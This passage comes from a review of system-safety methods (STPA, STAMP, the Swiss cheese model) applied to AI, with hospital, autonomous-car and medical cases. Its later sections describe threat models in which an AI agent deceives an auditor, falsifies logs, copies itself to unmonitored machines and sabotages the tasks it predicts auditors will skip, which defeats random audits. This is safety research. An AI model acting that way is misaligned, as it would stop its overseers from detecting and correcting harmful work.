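Controllers can also be people or organisations, with other controllers above them. For example, a regulator sets rules for a manufacturer, whose managers set procedures for the engineers who build the software that runs a machine. Each level imposes constraints on the one below and needs feedback on whether those constraints are being met.

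Kroll and colleagues describe a series of fatal accidents that involved several of these levels. When Boeing added a new subsystem to the 737 MAX 8, it argued to regulators that the subsystem's successful use in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety. The airliner's version differed in important ways, which nobody explained to the pilots, and the accidents followed. In STAMP's terms, the regulators had misleading feedback and the pilots had process models of a slightly different aircraft.

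Kroll and colleagues conclude that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to a whole system and is hard to describe by looking at the parts. A good score on a fairness or robustness benchmark describes only one component. They consider such scores necessary for responsible design but not enough to show that a system is safe.

### The four steps in the hospital

Leveson and Thomas's handbook divides STPA into four steps. Analysts first agree on the losses and hazards. In a hospital, for example, the loss might be serious harm from late care, and the hazard an urgent patient waiting unnoticed. They then invert the hazard to get a constraint, in this case that the hospital must recognise every urgent patient within 15 minutes of arrival.

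The next step is to draw the control structure, usually as a diagram with the most powerful controllers at the top. Arrows pointing down show control actions, and arrows pointing up show feedback. This table gives the same information for an invented version of the hospital:

| Controller | Controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Hospital | Approves the system, sets reporting rules | Incident reports |
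| Managers | Nurses and engineers | Set staffing and time for review | Number of corrections nurses make, complaints |
| Engineers | Ranking model | Retrain it, change its settings | Nurses' corrections |
| Ranking model | Queue | Orders the patients | Patient records |
| Nurse | Queue | Reviews the ranking, moves patients | Ranking, records, what patients say |

The ranking model and the nurse both control the queue, and the hospital may come to rely on each to catch what the other misses.

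In the third step, analysts take each control action and look for circumstances in which it would be unsafe. The handbook gives them four categories to work through. For the nurse's review, they might write:

| Category | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The nurse leaves a patient who is having a stroke in the ordinary queue |
| Provided | The nurse moves an urgent patient down because the record shows an old diagnosis |
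| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The nurse reviews a patient's record before a blood test result arrives, and does not look again |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The nurse's shift ends after 600 records, and nobody reviews the 400 lowest-ranked patients |

Finally, analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might happen. Possible causes include missing feedback, a mistaken process model or a bad rule for choosing actions. In a simple scenario for the stroke patient, which a fault tree would probably include, the laboratory's computer breaks down and the nurse never receives a test result.

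A fault tree of component failures would miss this scenario. The hospital's managers count how often nurses correct the ranking and take a falling count to mean the model is improving. After a month with few corrections, they cut the time allowed for review. Nurses then find fewer of the model's mistakes, so the count falls further and the managers cut the time again.

Suppose that the model misses one urgent patient a day throughout, or 365 a year:

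| Share of misses that nurses catch | Corrections managers see per year | Undetected urgent patients per year |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 292 | 73 |
| 60% | 219 | 146 |
| 40% | 146 | 219 |

The managers see corrections fall by half while the number of undetected patients triples. The model still meets its specification, and the nurses do what they can in the time they have. The mistake is in the managers' process model, because few corrections can mean either that the model is good or that the nurses are rushed.

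The hospital's fault tree includes the nurse's oversight only as an event with a fixed probability of 0.2. An analyst who already suspected the managers' target could add it to the tree. With STPA, an analyst is more likely to discover the target, because the managers are part of the control structure and the analyst has to consider what feedback they rely on.

The scenario also suggests a safety requirement that managers get feedback about the patients everyone missed. At the original catch rate, a random check of 50 patients a day would find one of them only about every 100 days. The hospital would learn more by looking up the original ranking of every patient who later comes back as an emergency.

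### STPA for machines that learn

Engineers were using STPA on machines with learned components well before most AI safety writers mentioned it. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers, the earliest from 2015. Self-driving road vehicles were the most common subject, and others included ships, drones, warehouse-style mobile robots and a smart television. Seventeen of the papers modified STPA or combined it with another technique, such as a fault tree.

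Only two of the 31 modelled how people developed the system as well as how it operated. Qi and colleagues considered this a serious gap, because a machine learning failure may come from the data or the training. They proposed an extension, DeepSTPA, that adds control loops for each stage of development and for the layers inside a neural network.

The DeepSTPA paper tested the method on a published design for an emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning, and compared the result with an earlier STPA of emergency braking by other researchers. The new development loops revealed developer mistakes, such as leaving a secondary goal out of the reward function, and the analysis of layers revealed technical problems, such as a setting that makes the network extract too little information from its input.

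The development loops seem the more useful addition, since choosing a reward function is a decision that someone controls. The benefit of analysing layers is less clear, because it led to requirements such as replaying past experience during training, which a specialist would probably already know about. Qi and colleagues rated their own method, DeepSTPA, as more comprehensive than STPA but also slower and more difficult.

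Diemert and Weber studied self-adaptive software, in which one part does the job and another part adjusts it. Most earlier hazard analyses had assumed that the adjusting part would work correctly, although it is complex software that can go wrong. Diemert and Weber kept all four steps of STPA and added one, in which analysts classify each adjustment by whether it affects safety and whether engineers can show in advance that it is safe. They also supplied a generic control structure and a checklist of possible causes.

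They did the analyses themselves, using a toy water heater of their own and published descriptions of the other two systems:

| System | Hazards | Unsafe control actions | Loss scenarios | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water heater | 1 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Wireless sensor network | 2 | 29 | 33 | 48 |
| Underwater vehicle | 3 | 45 | 60 | 50 |

In one scenario, a sensor on the underwater vehicle slows down. The software detects this and adapts, but its stored information about how speed affects accuracy is wrong, so it chooses too high a speed and the vehicle records inaccurate measurements. A list of broken parts would include the slow sensor, but the hazard came from the software's response to it.

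### Discrimination and other social harms

STPA can be used to analyse more than crashes, since a loss can involve anything that stakeholders value. In *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks*, Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2022) tested whether it could find social and ethical risks in the prescription drug monitoring programmes that US states run. Some of these programmes use a machine learning score to estimate a patient's risk of misusing drugs. The researchers did the analysis themselves, on a hypothetical programme modelled on real ones.

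They kept the standard procedure but treated social and ethical harms as hazards, and looked for design changes that would reduce them. The wider system matters because a doctor who sees a high score might refuse painkillers to a patient who needs them, even if the software calculated the score as intended.

*Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (2023) argues more generally that such risks often come from the interaction between development choices and the context of use, rather than directly from poor development decisions or low performance. Amodei and colleagues' definition of an accident, which requires poor design, would exclude many of these harms.

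Shalaleh Rismani, who had worked on the prescription study, also led a comparison of STPA with FMEA. Rismani and colleagues had found in earlier interviews with practitioners that both methods could give useful structure to work on social and ethical risks, but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both methods to text-to-image software.

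Rismani, a part-time intern at Google Research during the project, spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, and three co-authors commented on drafts. The analyses drew on publications, workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who had developed, evaluated or managed such software. None of the authors had ten years' experience in safety engineering.

They looked separately at how developers prepare training data, how they combine the image model with filters for unsafe content, and how a film-maker might use the finished product. The two methods produced similar numbers of findings:

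| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a film-maker | 11 | 9 |

Both methods showed, for example, that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so the software might not recognise words that artists from those groups use.

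STPA also revealed problems between teams. In one, the people responsible for ethical risks send their filtering requirements too late for the product team to use. In another, the product team never sees the results of the filter that checks finished images. These findings are useful because an audit of the image model alone would not show either problem. But the same person did both analyses with the same information, so one may have influenced the other.

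Rismani and colleagues used both methods unchanged, and took this as a sign that safety engineering could be useful for machine learning in general. They called the work a proof of concept and did not complete a full analysis. It falls just short of an application on the three levels of uptake, because they analysed a typical product pieced together from interviews and publications, without access to any particular company's system.

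Other AI writers recommended these ideas without carrying out the procedure. Koessler and Schuett included STPA among their ten techniques for AGI companies, Roel Dobbe drew seven lessons for AI from system safety, and Hendrycks's *X-Risk Analysis* included a redrawn version of Leveson's control structure.

### Later work on medical and frontier AI

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) included the text-to-image analysis as one of three cases. The other two were medical systems under development. One, in the Netherlands, used a linear model to warn doctors that a premature baby might be developing sepsis. The other, in Canada, used reinforcement learning to choose insulin doses for people with diabetes. Rismani again led the analysis, after one meeting with the developers of the sepsis system and monthly meetings over eight months with two reinforcement learning researchers,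 one of whom worked on insulin dosing.

This time the researchers did adapt STPA, and published the result as a guideline called PHASE. It keeps the four steps but changes how analysts interpret them. Analysts consider a wider range of losses, such as the loss of patients' privacy in the sepsis case. They draw boundaries around the work of developing or using a system instead of around the model, because developers can choose the training data but have little direct control over what a neural network learns from it.

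PHASE also allows a component to change roles. A sepsis alert is advice if doctors may ignore it, but it acts as a controller if the hospital requires them to follow it. Analysts have to consider loss scenarios in which retraining or wider use changes what a system can do faster than anyone updates the safeguards.

Some of these changes had precedents. Under the handbook, stakeholders could already count anything as a loss, and Diemert and Weber had analysed software that changes during use. The change of roles is more helpful, because a hospital could turn advice into control through a staff policy, without altering any software.

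The sepsis case also shows that testing the model alone can miss hazards. The model could perform acceptably in an audit, yet a baby could still die because a doctor misread an imperfect alert or trusted it too much. Rismani and colleagues refined the guideline after students on a graduate course tried it. They acknowledged that their three cases could not represent AI systems in general.

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) extended STPA to the most capable general-purpose models by analysing a scenario from a published outline of a safety case. In the scenario, an AI company does research with the help of an agent that it does not fully trust and that might leak confidential code.

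Mylius followed the standard steps and found causes that involved people as well as software. In one loss scenario, staff delay shutting the agent down because they are under pressure to finish their research. In another, the agent persuades a human auditor that its suspicious work is harmless. These scenarios are plausible, but Mylius analysed only one of six losses and one of 18 hazards, and no company had supplied details of a real system. Mylius recommended a trial with a developer as the next step.

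All of the frontier developers had published frontier safety frameworks by the time of the paper. Some frameworks described expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but Mylius found no detailed account of a structured method for identifying hazards in any of them. This suggests that a public commitment to manage dangerous capabilities was not enough to make companies adopt hazard analysis, or at least publish it.

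In December 2025, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues applied STAMP to the possibility of people losing control of AI, in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They considered a simple loop in which a person controls a process that contains an AI, and listed ways each part of the loop could contribute to that loss of control. The person might underestimate what the AI can do, or react too slowly. An organisation might depend on the AI so heavily that nobody is willing to switch it off. The organisation might also relax its safeguards after a period without incidents that was due to luck.

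The list provides prompts for the later steps of an ordinary STPA. Barrett and colleagues tried it on an invented intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in chat messages, and reported that it was straightforward to apply. They left out systems with several interacting agents, AI that modifies itself, and the managers and regulators above the human controller. The last omission is a pity, because STAMP's coverage of the levels above the operator is one of its main attractions.

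It is harder to say whether control theory can describe an AI that works against its controllers. Yampolskiy and Fox had thought that simple constraints were useless against a sufficiently clever machine. Barrett and colleagues point out that STAMP already deals with people, who can also be deceptive and whose brains are hard to inspect. They add that a chief executive controls an organisation far more capable than any one person. But they accept that an AI could deceive people faster and on a larger scale than any employee could.

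If an advanced AI cannot be controlled at all, no control structure will make it safe. Barrett and colleagues argue that trying to draw one could still help designers realise that they should not build the system. This is a reasonable use of the method, but it depends on the designers recognising that their controls would not work. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether the approach extends to AI far more capable than people.

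### Labour, judgement and evidence

The most common practical objection to STPA is that it takes too long. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, describe it as labour-intensive, dependent on experts and therefore poorly suited to companies that release software quickly. Mylius replies that a team can start with its most serious losses and reuse much of the analysis later. In a pilot at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service, and fixing them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a modest effort for a large company, but the pilot concerned the service's reliability, not the safety of an AI model.

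Hong and colleagues tried to reduce the work by using GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, for parts of the analysis. Their example was an app that recommends walking trails. They identified 20 kinds of stakeholder and 145 losses, and the model helped them list 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars. They then merged the hazards into 50 and designed controls for three.

Some of the results were valuable, such as the hazard that the app recommends trails in dangerous conditions. Others were not really hazards. One entry, that the system "lacks a centralized dashboard", describes a missing feature, not a state of the system that could hurt anyone. Automation made the list easy to produce, but people still had to decide which entries mattered, which is much of the skilled work.

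STPA's results also depend heavily on who does the analysis. Diemert and Weber note that analysts may draw the control structure differently, and every later step depends on it. An analyst who left the managers out of the hospital's control structure would probably never find the scenario about review time. Rismani and colleagues add that a company that rewards fast launches may influence how thorough its analysts are.

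Language models vary in the same way. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) includes two models' lists of losses for the same drug-delivery device. Both lists had nine losses, including a patient's death from the wrong dose, but only one included needlestick injuries to staff, and only the other included environmental harm from disposal. An analysis based on one list could therefore miss a hazard that the other would have revealed. PHASE addresses this variation by having several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their results, which helps but multiplies the labour.

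Another objection is that STPA gives no probabilities. Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best available option for frontier AI, because there is little data and the worst events have no precedent. That is fair for a catastrophe that has never happened, but the lack of probabilities would be a limitation in the hospital. STPA could reveal the problems with review time and late blood tests, but the managers would need estimates to decide which to fix first. STPA can be used alongside methods that provide estimates, and some of the papers in Qi and colleagues' survey combined it with fault trees or a reliability calculation.

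The case for STPA is weakest on whether it reduces harm. Most of the AI studies report what the analysts found, often as a count of unsafe control actions. A longer list may reflect a more thorough search or only a more detailed diagram. Rismani and colleagues checked their findings against published research, which can confirm known problems but cannot show whether the new ones are real. The Google result is more persuasive because it refers to actual incidents, but it is still a judgement made afterwards about what would have happened.

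Diemert and Weber acknowledge that they did not test whether different analysts would reach the same results or whether their version works better than ordinary STPA. They suggest a trial in which separate groups analyse the same system with each method. A more demanding test would also track the system in use and compare each group's findings with the incidents that occurred. Such studies are difficult to run, as Diemert and Weber point out, and none of the AI studies described here did one.

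## The sociotechnical critique of AI safety, 2019–2023

Several of the STPA studies found hazards in how teams and managers worked, not in the software. Between 2019 and 2023, other researchers turned this observation into a criticism of the field, arguing that people working on safety and fairness looked for hazards in the model when many lay in the sociotechnical system around it. A sociotechnical system is the technology and the people, organisations and rules that shape how it behaves in use.

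### Five abstraction traps

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argued that fairness is a property of a whole institution, such as a court or an employer, so a tool can't be fair by itself. The paper was a response to computer scientists who had proposed many mathematical definitions of a fair model and built algorithms to satisfy them. They relied on abstraction, which means describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else.

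Their main example is software that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court hearing. Judges consult it when they decide whom to release before trial. Its designers could fall into five traps:

- The framing trap is leaving out part of the system that determines the outcome. The software produces a score, but a judge decides who goes to jail.
- The portability trap is reusing a tool in a setting it doesn't suit. Even two neighbouring courts may have different concerns about fairness.
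- The formalism trap is treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of fairness. It is illegal to fire someone because of their race, but it may be legal to fire the same person for another reason, so the outcome alone does not settle the question.
- The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a tool changes the people who use it. A judge who sees a score for dangerousness in every case may give less thought to rehabilitation.
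- The solutionism trap is assuming that the answer must be technical. A court could release people charged with non-violent crimes by default, and would then have less need for scores.

To illustrate the framing trap, suppose the software recommends detaining 30 out of 100 defendants in each of two racial groups. The judge overrules it and releases 10 of those 30 people in the first group but only 2 in the second. The court then detains 20 people from the first group and 28 from the second, although the software recommended detention equally often for both.

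Selbst and colleagues advise designers to consider the traps in reverse order, starting with whether to build anything. They also advise including at least one social element, such as the judge, in the system being analysed. STPA analysts do something similar when they draw a control structure, but Selbst and colleagues took their ideas from science and technology studies, a branch of social science, rather than from safety engineering. The traps make a useful checklist of common oversights, but they are not a procedure for tracing a harm to its causes.

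### Three AI safety problems and some real cases

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe applied similar reasoning to AI safety. They wrote the paper for a 2020 workshop and posted it online in December 2023. They matched three of the five problems in Amodei and colleagues' agenda with real cases and asked what the agenda's vocabulary left out.

For safe exploration, they chose two car crashes. In one, in May 2016, a Tesla running on its Autopilot software hit a truck crossing a highway in Florida, killing the car's driver. The software had not distinguished the truck's white side from the bright sky. The driver could have braked at any time, so the car had what AI safety researchers call safe interruptibility, but this is of little use to someone who doesn't realise they need to intervene. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates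 transport accidents in the United States, found that the driver had relied too heavily on Autopilot. Tesla tried to check that drivers were paying attention by monitoring how they handled the steering wheel, but this was not effective.

In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check afterwards how operators had behaved, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that they rarely did. Raji and Dobbe argue that Uber was in effect testing its product on the public and should have expected failures, so what mattered was whether the safeguards worked when the software failed.

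Raji and Dobbe make a good point about safeguards, but they overstate one finding. They report that the NTSB gave Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause. Dobbe later wrote, more carefully, that the NTSB identified the operator's role as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors that came from its culture.

The crashes also fit safe exploration rather loosely. Amodei and colleagues were concerned with harm a system might do while trying out actions to learn. Mistaking a truck for the sky looks more like distributional shift, which Raji and Dobbe did not examine.

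On negative side effects, Raji and Dobbe discuss a lawsuit over the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations that exposed private viewing records. This harm came from how the company chose to develop a model, so penalising the model for changing its surroundings would not have prevented it. They add that companies often rely on poorly paid workers to label training data. Designers may know about such harms and accept them, whereas Amodei and colleagues had defined accidents as unintended.

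The example used for scalable oversight is an IBM Watson tool for recommending cancer treatments. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy laws kept the developers from using patient records, so the tool drew on medical guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general to help doctors. It also adapted poorly to new evidence. In 2018, US regulators approved a cancer drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines for lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations.

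The case shows how a substitute for the right data can limit a system, however good its algorithm is. However, Raji and Dobbe imply that problems like the new drug led MD Anderson to end the project, and a medical journal had already reported the break with IBM in 2017. The project was an expensive failure, but human oversight worked in the sense that the project ended before doctors trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

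The paper draws on accident investigations, a hospital audit, court cases and journalism. It does not cite Leveson, although its conclusion that failures come from interactions with users and other stakeholders is close to hers. Raji and Dobbe chose the cases to fit the three problems, so the paper can show that the agenda leaves out some causes of harm but not how often those causes matter.

### Forty-eight reports on one crash

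Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, examined the Uber crash in much more detail. Macrae, who studies safety at Nottingham University Business School, collected 48 public documents: 18 from the NTSB, 7 reviews and posts from Uber, and 23 press reports.

Macrae labelled each relevant fact in these documents, then compared the labels and grouped them into broader patterns until the patterns accounted for the whole event. Finally, Macrae compared the results with existing theories of accidents, including Leveson's. The analysis produced 24 patterns in five domains, whose initials form the name SOTEC.

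| Domain | Where the risk comes from | Example from the Uber crash |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Connections between parts of the system | One software error prevented later steps from working |
| Organisational | Supervision and safety management | Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one |
| Technological | What the equipment can and cannot do | Uber disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car |
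| Epistemic | What the organisation knows about its system | Staff took days to review some near misses |
| Cultural | Shared beliefs, habits and pressures | Staff could not halt testing when they had safety concerns |

These risks combined in the last few seconds. The car detected the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact, as she was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it lost the record of her movements that it needed to predict her path.

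The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Engineers had added a one-second delay to prevent the car from braking for false alarms, and at 39 miles per hour the car travelled about 17 metres during the delay. The operator heard an alarm only 0.2 seconds before the collision. The designers had prevented the software from braking hard at that point because they assumed the operator would.

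Macrae connects these technical choices to pressures inside Uber. According to press reports, the company wanted to give passengers a smoother ride, which encouraged the delay, and to drive more miles, which encouraged the move to a single operator. A few days before the crash, a manager advised colleagues not to "drive the cars more than is necessary". Macrae concludes that companies should test no faster than they can learn from the results.

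This analysis explains the crash better than a list of software faults would. But much of the evidence about Uber's culture comes from press interviews with current and former staff, and Macrae calls the framework provisional because it rests on one case. The five domains are also broad enough to fit almost any accident in hindsight. To learn whether they help prevent accidents, someone would have to apply them to a system before it failed.

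Macrae suggests that the framework could apply outside transport, and gives a medical example similar to the hospital's ranking model. A model for pneumonia patients rated those who also had asthma as lower risk. These patients had better outcomes in the data only because their hospital sent them straight to intensive care. Using the model to decide whom to admit could have deprived them of the care that was keeping them alive.

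### Dobbe's seven lessons

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) made the link to safety engineering that the 2020 workshop paper lacked. The chapter takes seven lessons from Leveson's book and pairs each with a practical tool.

| Leveson's lesson | Dobbe's tool | Example or reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety | Look for hazards in the whole system | Biased policing produces biased arrest data, which then trains the next model |
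| 2. Accidents involve the whole sociotechnical system, and a chain of events cannot describe them adequately | Set constraints on equipment, people and organisations | Autopilot could be limited to situations where errors in its vision cannot create a hazard |
| 3. Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk | Write a process model of what the controller must achieve, do, observe and know | Dutch fraud detection |
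| 4. Operator error is a product of the operator's environment | Align the mental models of designers, operators and affected people, and design controls that tolerate mistakes | Uber's test operator |
| 5. Reliable software is not necessarily safe | Use STPA, including on the organisations that supply the software | Developers build large language models without clear safety requirements |
| 6. Systems tend to move towards higher risk | Use audits, accident investigations and reporting systems | Pressure to cut costs weakens safeguards |
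| 7. Blame is the enemy of safety | Build a "just culture" in which people can report problems without fear | Boeing's culture before the 737 MAX crashes |

Developers usually train a model to raise the probability of a good output. In the third lesson, Dobbe argues that this combines many different dangers into one number without describing any of them, and that it never guarantees safety. The process model is meant to make the dangers explicit. It states the goals and safety constraints, and requires that the controller can influence the process, observe its state and predict how it will respond.

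Dobbe applies this to fraud detection in the Netherlands, where a court ruled a government risk-profiling system called SyRI unlawful in 2020. In the country's childcare benefits scandal, which also involved automated risk classification, officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. A proper process model would have included the effect of a false accusation on a family's finances and health. The designers could then have added a constraint, such as requiring a proper way for families to contest the decision.

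The constraint is sensible, but Dobbe also claims that such an analysis would "naturally" have identified the hazards. This is easier to believe in hindsight, because officials who thought of undetected fraud as the only loss could have drawn a process model that left the families out.

The tools for the fourth lesson are more concrete and include three of Leveson's principles for sharing control between people and machines: operators should have more than one way to act, be able to act in small steps, and see mistakes in time to reverse them. In the hospital, a nurse should be able to call a doctor even when the ranking software freezes, move one patient without reordering the whole queue, and see and undo a mistaken move.

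The last two lessons depend on each other. A reporting system can reveal a growing risk, but people won't use it if they expect to be punished or if managers never respond. Dobbe borrows advice on this from Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, who recommends that organisations keep safety inquiries separate from performance reviews, allow appeals, and involve staff in deciding who runs the process.

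Dobbe explains Leveson's ideas clearly but applies them only in hindsight, to well-known failures. Dobbe admits that expecting the tools to transfer easily would be naive, because AI systems are so flexible that it is hard to write a good process model for them. Dobbe also warns that whoever draws the model gains power over everyone in it.

### When people disagree about what is safe

STPA begins with stakeholders agreeing on which losses matter. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) considers what developers should do when stakeholders disagree. The paper draws on both literatures behind the critique. Its first version, from 2019, cites Selbst and colleagues, and the 2021 version quotes Leveson on safety as an emergent property.

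Dobbe and colleagues compare the word "safe" to the word "heap". If someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, it is unclear when the sand stops being a heap. Some philosophers think a heap requires an exact minimum number of grains, but that nobody knows the number. Others think no such number exists, or that it depends on how a community uses the word.

The paper matches each view with an approach to AI. Researchers who want to align AI with human values tend to treat people's preferences as facts that a machine can learn from their behaviour. Critics who think values are too varied for any model to capture often favour refusal, such as rejecting facial recognition altogether. Many fairness researchers choose a definition of bias and aim for equitable outcomes under it.

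Dobbe and colleagues think each approach is incomplete. Machines can't learn much from behaviour that is hard to observe, and watching people closely may be wrong in itself. Refusal may stop a bad system without producing a better one. A measure of bias may leave out what the affected people care about.

The philosopher Ruth Chang uses the term "hard choice" for a choice between options that matter about equally but are too different to rank. A hospital, for example, might have to choose between seeing patients in severe pain sooner and slightly reducing the risk of a missed stroke. More data would help it predict the consequences but would not settle how to weigh pain against that risk.

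Dobbe and colleagues propose that developers return to such choices throughout a project, as they agree on the system's purpose, select what it will represent, decide what it will optimise and fit it into its setting. They also propose that developers treat dissent as feedback. If a patients' group objects to the ranking, for example, the objection may be evidence that the hospital specified the wrong goal. The proposal fills a gap in hazard analysis, but it is a conceptual guide, and the paper does not test it on a working system.

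### Replacing technical work or adding to it

None of these writers wants to abandon technical research. Selbst and colleagues describe most individual papers on fair machine learning as "excellent on their own terms". Kroll and colleagues write that they "do not dismiss" technical improvements, but want people to judge them by their effect on the whole system.

The Uber crash supports this position. Macrae reports that the Volvo braking system would probably have prevented Herzberg's death if Uber had left it on. The system was a purely technical safeguard, though turning it off was a management decision.

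The hospital's figures show why a better model is not always enough. Suppose engineers cut the model's miss rate from 5 to 2.5 per cent.

| | Model's misses per day | Share nurses catch | Undetected urgent patients per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 80% | 73 |
| Better model, same review | 0.5 | 80% | 37 |
| Better model, nurses trust it more | 0.5 | 50% | 91 |

The improvement halves the number of undetected patients if nothing else changes. But if nurses respond by checking less carefully, the hospital could end up worse off.

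The practical dispute is more about who should have authority over safety. Kroll and colleagues object to leaving it mainly to technical experts, since a failed test makes no difference if managers release the product anyway. They list six lessons from past disasters that they think the AI industry has not learned: organisations underestimate risk, reward growth over safety, rush their work, suppress bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility onto operators.

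One example is Silicon Valley Bank, whose own stress test showed that rising interest rates could cause serious losses. The bank changed the assumptions in its risk model and collapsed about two and a half years later. Another is the operator of Uber's self-driving car, who was charged with negligent homicide. Such people act as a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they had little control over.

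Kroll and colleagues also describe a success within the technology industry: site reliability engineering, which large internet companies use to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate, and engineers can delay new features when a service exceeds it. The approach works partly because downtime costs the company money. Kroll and colleagues accept that regulation may be necessary where safety conflicts with a company's interests.

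Kroll and colleagues' claim that the lessons remain unlearned is plausible. They support it with past disasters, brief descriptions of the AI industry and earlier studies of practitioners, some of whom reported that their organisations' structures and incentives hindered their work. But some of their statements about the industry are too general. They write, for instance, that safety reviews cannot veto a release, yet OpenAI's 2022 framework for code-writing models and its 2023 Preparedness Framework both included rules for when to stop, though managers might not obey them. Kroll and colleagues also leave open whether STAMP will work for AI, since developers specify much of a model's behaviour through data instead of explicit instructions.

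### Systems that act against their overseers

In the real cases this literature discusses, software made mistakes but did not resist control. The Uber car, for example, did not try to hide its errors from the operator. It is therefore uncertain how well the critique applies to an AI system that works against the people supervising it.

Macrae (2021), in *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, compares two ways to respond when AI goes wrong. In the film *Blade Runner*, specialists secretly hunt down and destroy rogue humanoid AIs. Air crash investigators, nicknamed "tin kickers", look for causes throughout a system, work openly with everyone involved and avoid assigning blame. Macrae prefers the investigators' approach and wants arrangements for it in place long before anyone has to hunt down rogue AIs.

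Accident investigation is useful for cars and hospitals, but it requires trustworthy evidence from accidents that have already happened. Investigators would struggle if the first AI accident were irreversible, or if the AI had altered the records.

Kroll and colleagues reject a focus on risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself and on risks from hypothetical future inventions. They think these concerns distract from how harm arises in specific, existing systems.

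A 2026 essay with the same title as Leveson's book, *Engineering a Safer World*, starts from the same theory. Its writer modelled the risk of losing control of AI at the UK's AI Security Institute in 2024, using one of Leveson's diagrams as a starting point. The writer agrees that disasters have no single root cause and that analysts should look at companies, regulators and society as well as the technology, but argues that AI differs from most technology because it can "act back" on any level of the hierarchy that is supposed to control it.

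According to the essay, an AI agent could interfere with every part of a control loop. It could falsify the logs that a developer relies on, copy itself to computers that nobody is monitoring, or influence regulators through lobbying. One breach could make the next easier, so loss of control might happen gradually rather than in a single event.

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks and sabotages 20 of them. Auditors who check 100 tasks at random should find about two cases of sabotage. But if the agent can predict which tasks they will check, it can sabotage 20 of the others instead. The auditors will then find nothing and may conclude that the agent is safe. The essay treats control as partly a security problem because an agent can manipulate ordinary feedback in this way.

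The essay lists possible attacks without estimating how likely they are, and it does not analyse a particular company, but it answers part of the objection from Kroll and colleagues. It places the agent among users, developers, managers and public institutions and examines how they affect one another, rather than treating AI as a disaster in itself. Kroll and colleagues recommend this kind of analysis, to which the essay adds the agent as a participant whose behaviour may be hostile.

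The remedies also partly overlap. A culture in which staff can report problems helps with both honest mistakes and deliberate sabotage, but sabotage also calls for logs that the agent can't change. According to the essay, automating AI research could leave fewer people able to notice problems or blow the whistle. Kroll and colleagues want internal critics to have protection and real influence, but these measures would help little if a company had automated the critics' jobs.

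## The Swiss cheese model and layered defences

Developers usually propose several safeguards at once because no single one deals with all of honest mistakes, careless managers and an AI that hides its errors. Engineers call this defence in depth, which means using several protections so that the failure of one does not cause a loss. James Reason's Swiss cheese model is the best-known picture of the idea. AI safety writers adopted it several years before anyone examined in detail whether their own protections would fail together.

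### Slices, holes and their causes

Reason was a psychologist at the University of Manchester who first researched motion sickness and disorientation. He became interested in everyday slips in the early 1970s, after absent-mindedly spooning cat food into a teapot. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces how he moved from such slips to industrial disasters. After Bhopal, Chernobyl and other accidents of the 1980s, investigators increasingly found that they could explain little by an operator's mistake without also examining the organisation. Nuclear engineers already relied on defence in depth, with automatic systems to back up the normal controls. Reason and the nuclear engineer John Wreathall extended the idea to training, maintenance and management. In 1987, Wreathall drew a set of overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, an Australian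 air accident investigator, later compared the diagram to Swiss cheese.

The familiar version of the model appeared in a medical journal article, Reason's *Human error* (2000). Each slice is a layer of defence, which may be equipment such as an alarm, a person such as a surgeon, or a procedure. Every layer has holes, or weaknesses, that open, close and move around. A hole in one layer usually does no harm, but an accident happens when holes in many layers briefly line up.

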